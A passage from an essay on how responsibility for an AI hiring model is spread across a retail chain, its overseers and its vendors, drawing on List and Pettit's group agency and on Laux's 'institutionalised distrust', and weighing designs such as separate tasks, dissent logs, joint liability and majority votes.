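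Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. A crowd at a bus stop doesn't qualify because it has no way of forming a view, but an organisation with procedures for reaching decisions may.

A puzzle about voting helps explain why they don't treat a group's view as just the sum of its members' views. Suppose the chain's rule is to suspend a model if it disadvantages women and the chain has no good justification for this. Three people vote:

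| | Does it disadvantage women? | Is a justification missing? | Suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance officer | Yes | No | No |
| HR director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for suspending the model, and a majority votes against suspending it. To avoid contradicting itself, the team could vote only on the reasons and do what they imply. It would then suspend the model even though two of its three members opposed doing so. The decision is the team's, and someone who knew only the members' own conclusions would not predict it.

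Holding the team responsible could let its members avoid responsibility themselves. If the wrongful rejections were "the team's decision", each member can regret them without changing how she works, and the team has no money to pay compensation. List and Pettit reply that the group's responsibility doesn't replace that of its members, who can still be responsible for how they set the group up, what they went along with and what they did in its name.

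Refusing to blame groups would let people organise themselves so that nobody answers for the harm they do together. Pettit's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the manslaughter case against it collapsed, because English law at the time required proof that someone senior enough to represent the company was guilty.

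List and Pettit's argument applies better to the chain than to a supervisory team that includes vendors' engineers. The chain has a board, decision procedures and the money to compensate applicants. The engineers work for other companies and have no vote on whether the chain suspends a model, so the team may lack the control that group responsibility requires. Holding the chain responsible, along with the individuals who failed in their own tasks, makes responsibility harder to escape.

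### Designs against dilution and what they cost

Giving each overseer a separate task is meant to keep people attentive. As Cymek and colleagues note, people loaf more when their contributions are redundant, when nobody can evaluate them individually and when a co-worker performs well. If only the analyst compares groups, she can't assume that the recruiter has done it. Separate tasks also make the two women less likely to miss the same problems, because they look at different evidence. But if the analyst is careless or on holiday, no one else will see a gap between groups, so the chain needs a trained deputy and someone to check that the tasks cover everything.

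Individual feedback has the most direct experimental support. The recruiter checks about 75 rejections a week, so planting an error in one file out of 20 would add about four files, or 20 minutes of reading. Someone would also have to prepare those files, and recruiters may resent the monitoring. Telling people that they are accountable may achieve less. In an experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may just be more likely to feel accountable.

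Making one executive above the team accountable makes it harder for everyone to blame someone else. British banking regulators already do this by requiring senior managers to have written responsibilities and penalising those who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2023, one of the regulators fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over his supervision of an IT supplier before a failed system migration. The regulators had already fined the bank itself £48.65 million, so holding him responsible did not excuse the bank. An HR director with similar duties would have good reason to press the parser's vendor for test results. However, she might become too cautious to approve useful software. The chain would also have to give her time and authority over suppliers, or she would be blamed for failures she could not prevent.

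Each overseer could also log her view before seeing the others', so that dissent is recorded. The log would show whether the compliance officer objected to a model and who overruled her. It would also stop her from claiming later that she had doubts she never recorded. But if an objection on file protects people from blame, they may object to everything, and managers will stop reading the objections. Applicants' lawyers may also obtain the log, which could tempt overseers to keep their entries vague.

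Joint and several liability directly affects companies rather than individual overseers. Either the chain or the vendor may have to pay the whole award, so neither gains much in court by blaming the other, and each has a reason to check the other's work. The drawback is that a company may pay for a fault it could not have prevented. Joint liability also does little to keep a recruiter attentive on a Friday afternoon unless her employer responds to the threat of a claim by giving her time, training or feedback.

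In 2024, the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed applying "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory, to AI oversight. Constitutions limit office-holders' powers in case they turn out to be incompetent or corrupt, and Laux would design oversight to guard against the same failings in overseers. His principles include requiring institutions to justify their oversight, making it transparent, letting people appeal, limiting each institution's powers, rotating auditors and making decisions collectively.

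Collective decisions can hinder deliberate misconduct, even if they are no better at catching honest mistakes than the duplicate checks that did poorly in the experiments. A recruiter who deliberately rejects foreign applicants will find this harder if a colleague has to confirm each rejection. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for hiring.

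Laux thinks two people are too few to improve accuracy by combining their judgements, and suggests adding a third if that is the aim. If three recruiters each catch 60% of errors and wrongly reverse 10% of correct rejections, a majority vote of their independent judgements would catch about 65% of errors and wrongly reverse about 3% of correct rejections. The vote mostly helps by preventing bad overrides, and it requires three times as much reading.

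Rotation has a drawback too, because a new auditor, who has less reason to please the chain, must first learn how its software works. Laux wrote mainly about public institutions, which legislators can bind by law. A private employer would have to adopt many of these rules voluntarily, and the HR director whose power they limit may be the one who decides whether to propose them.
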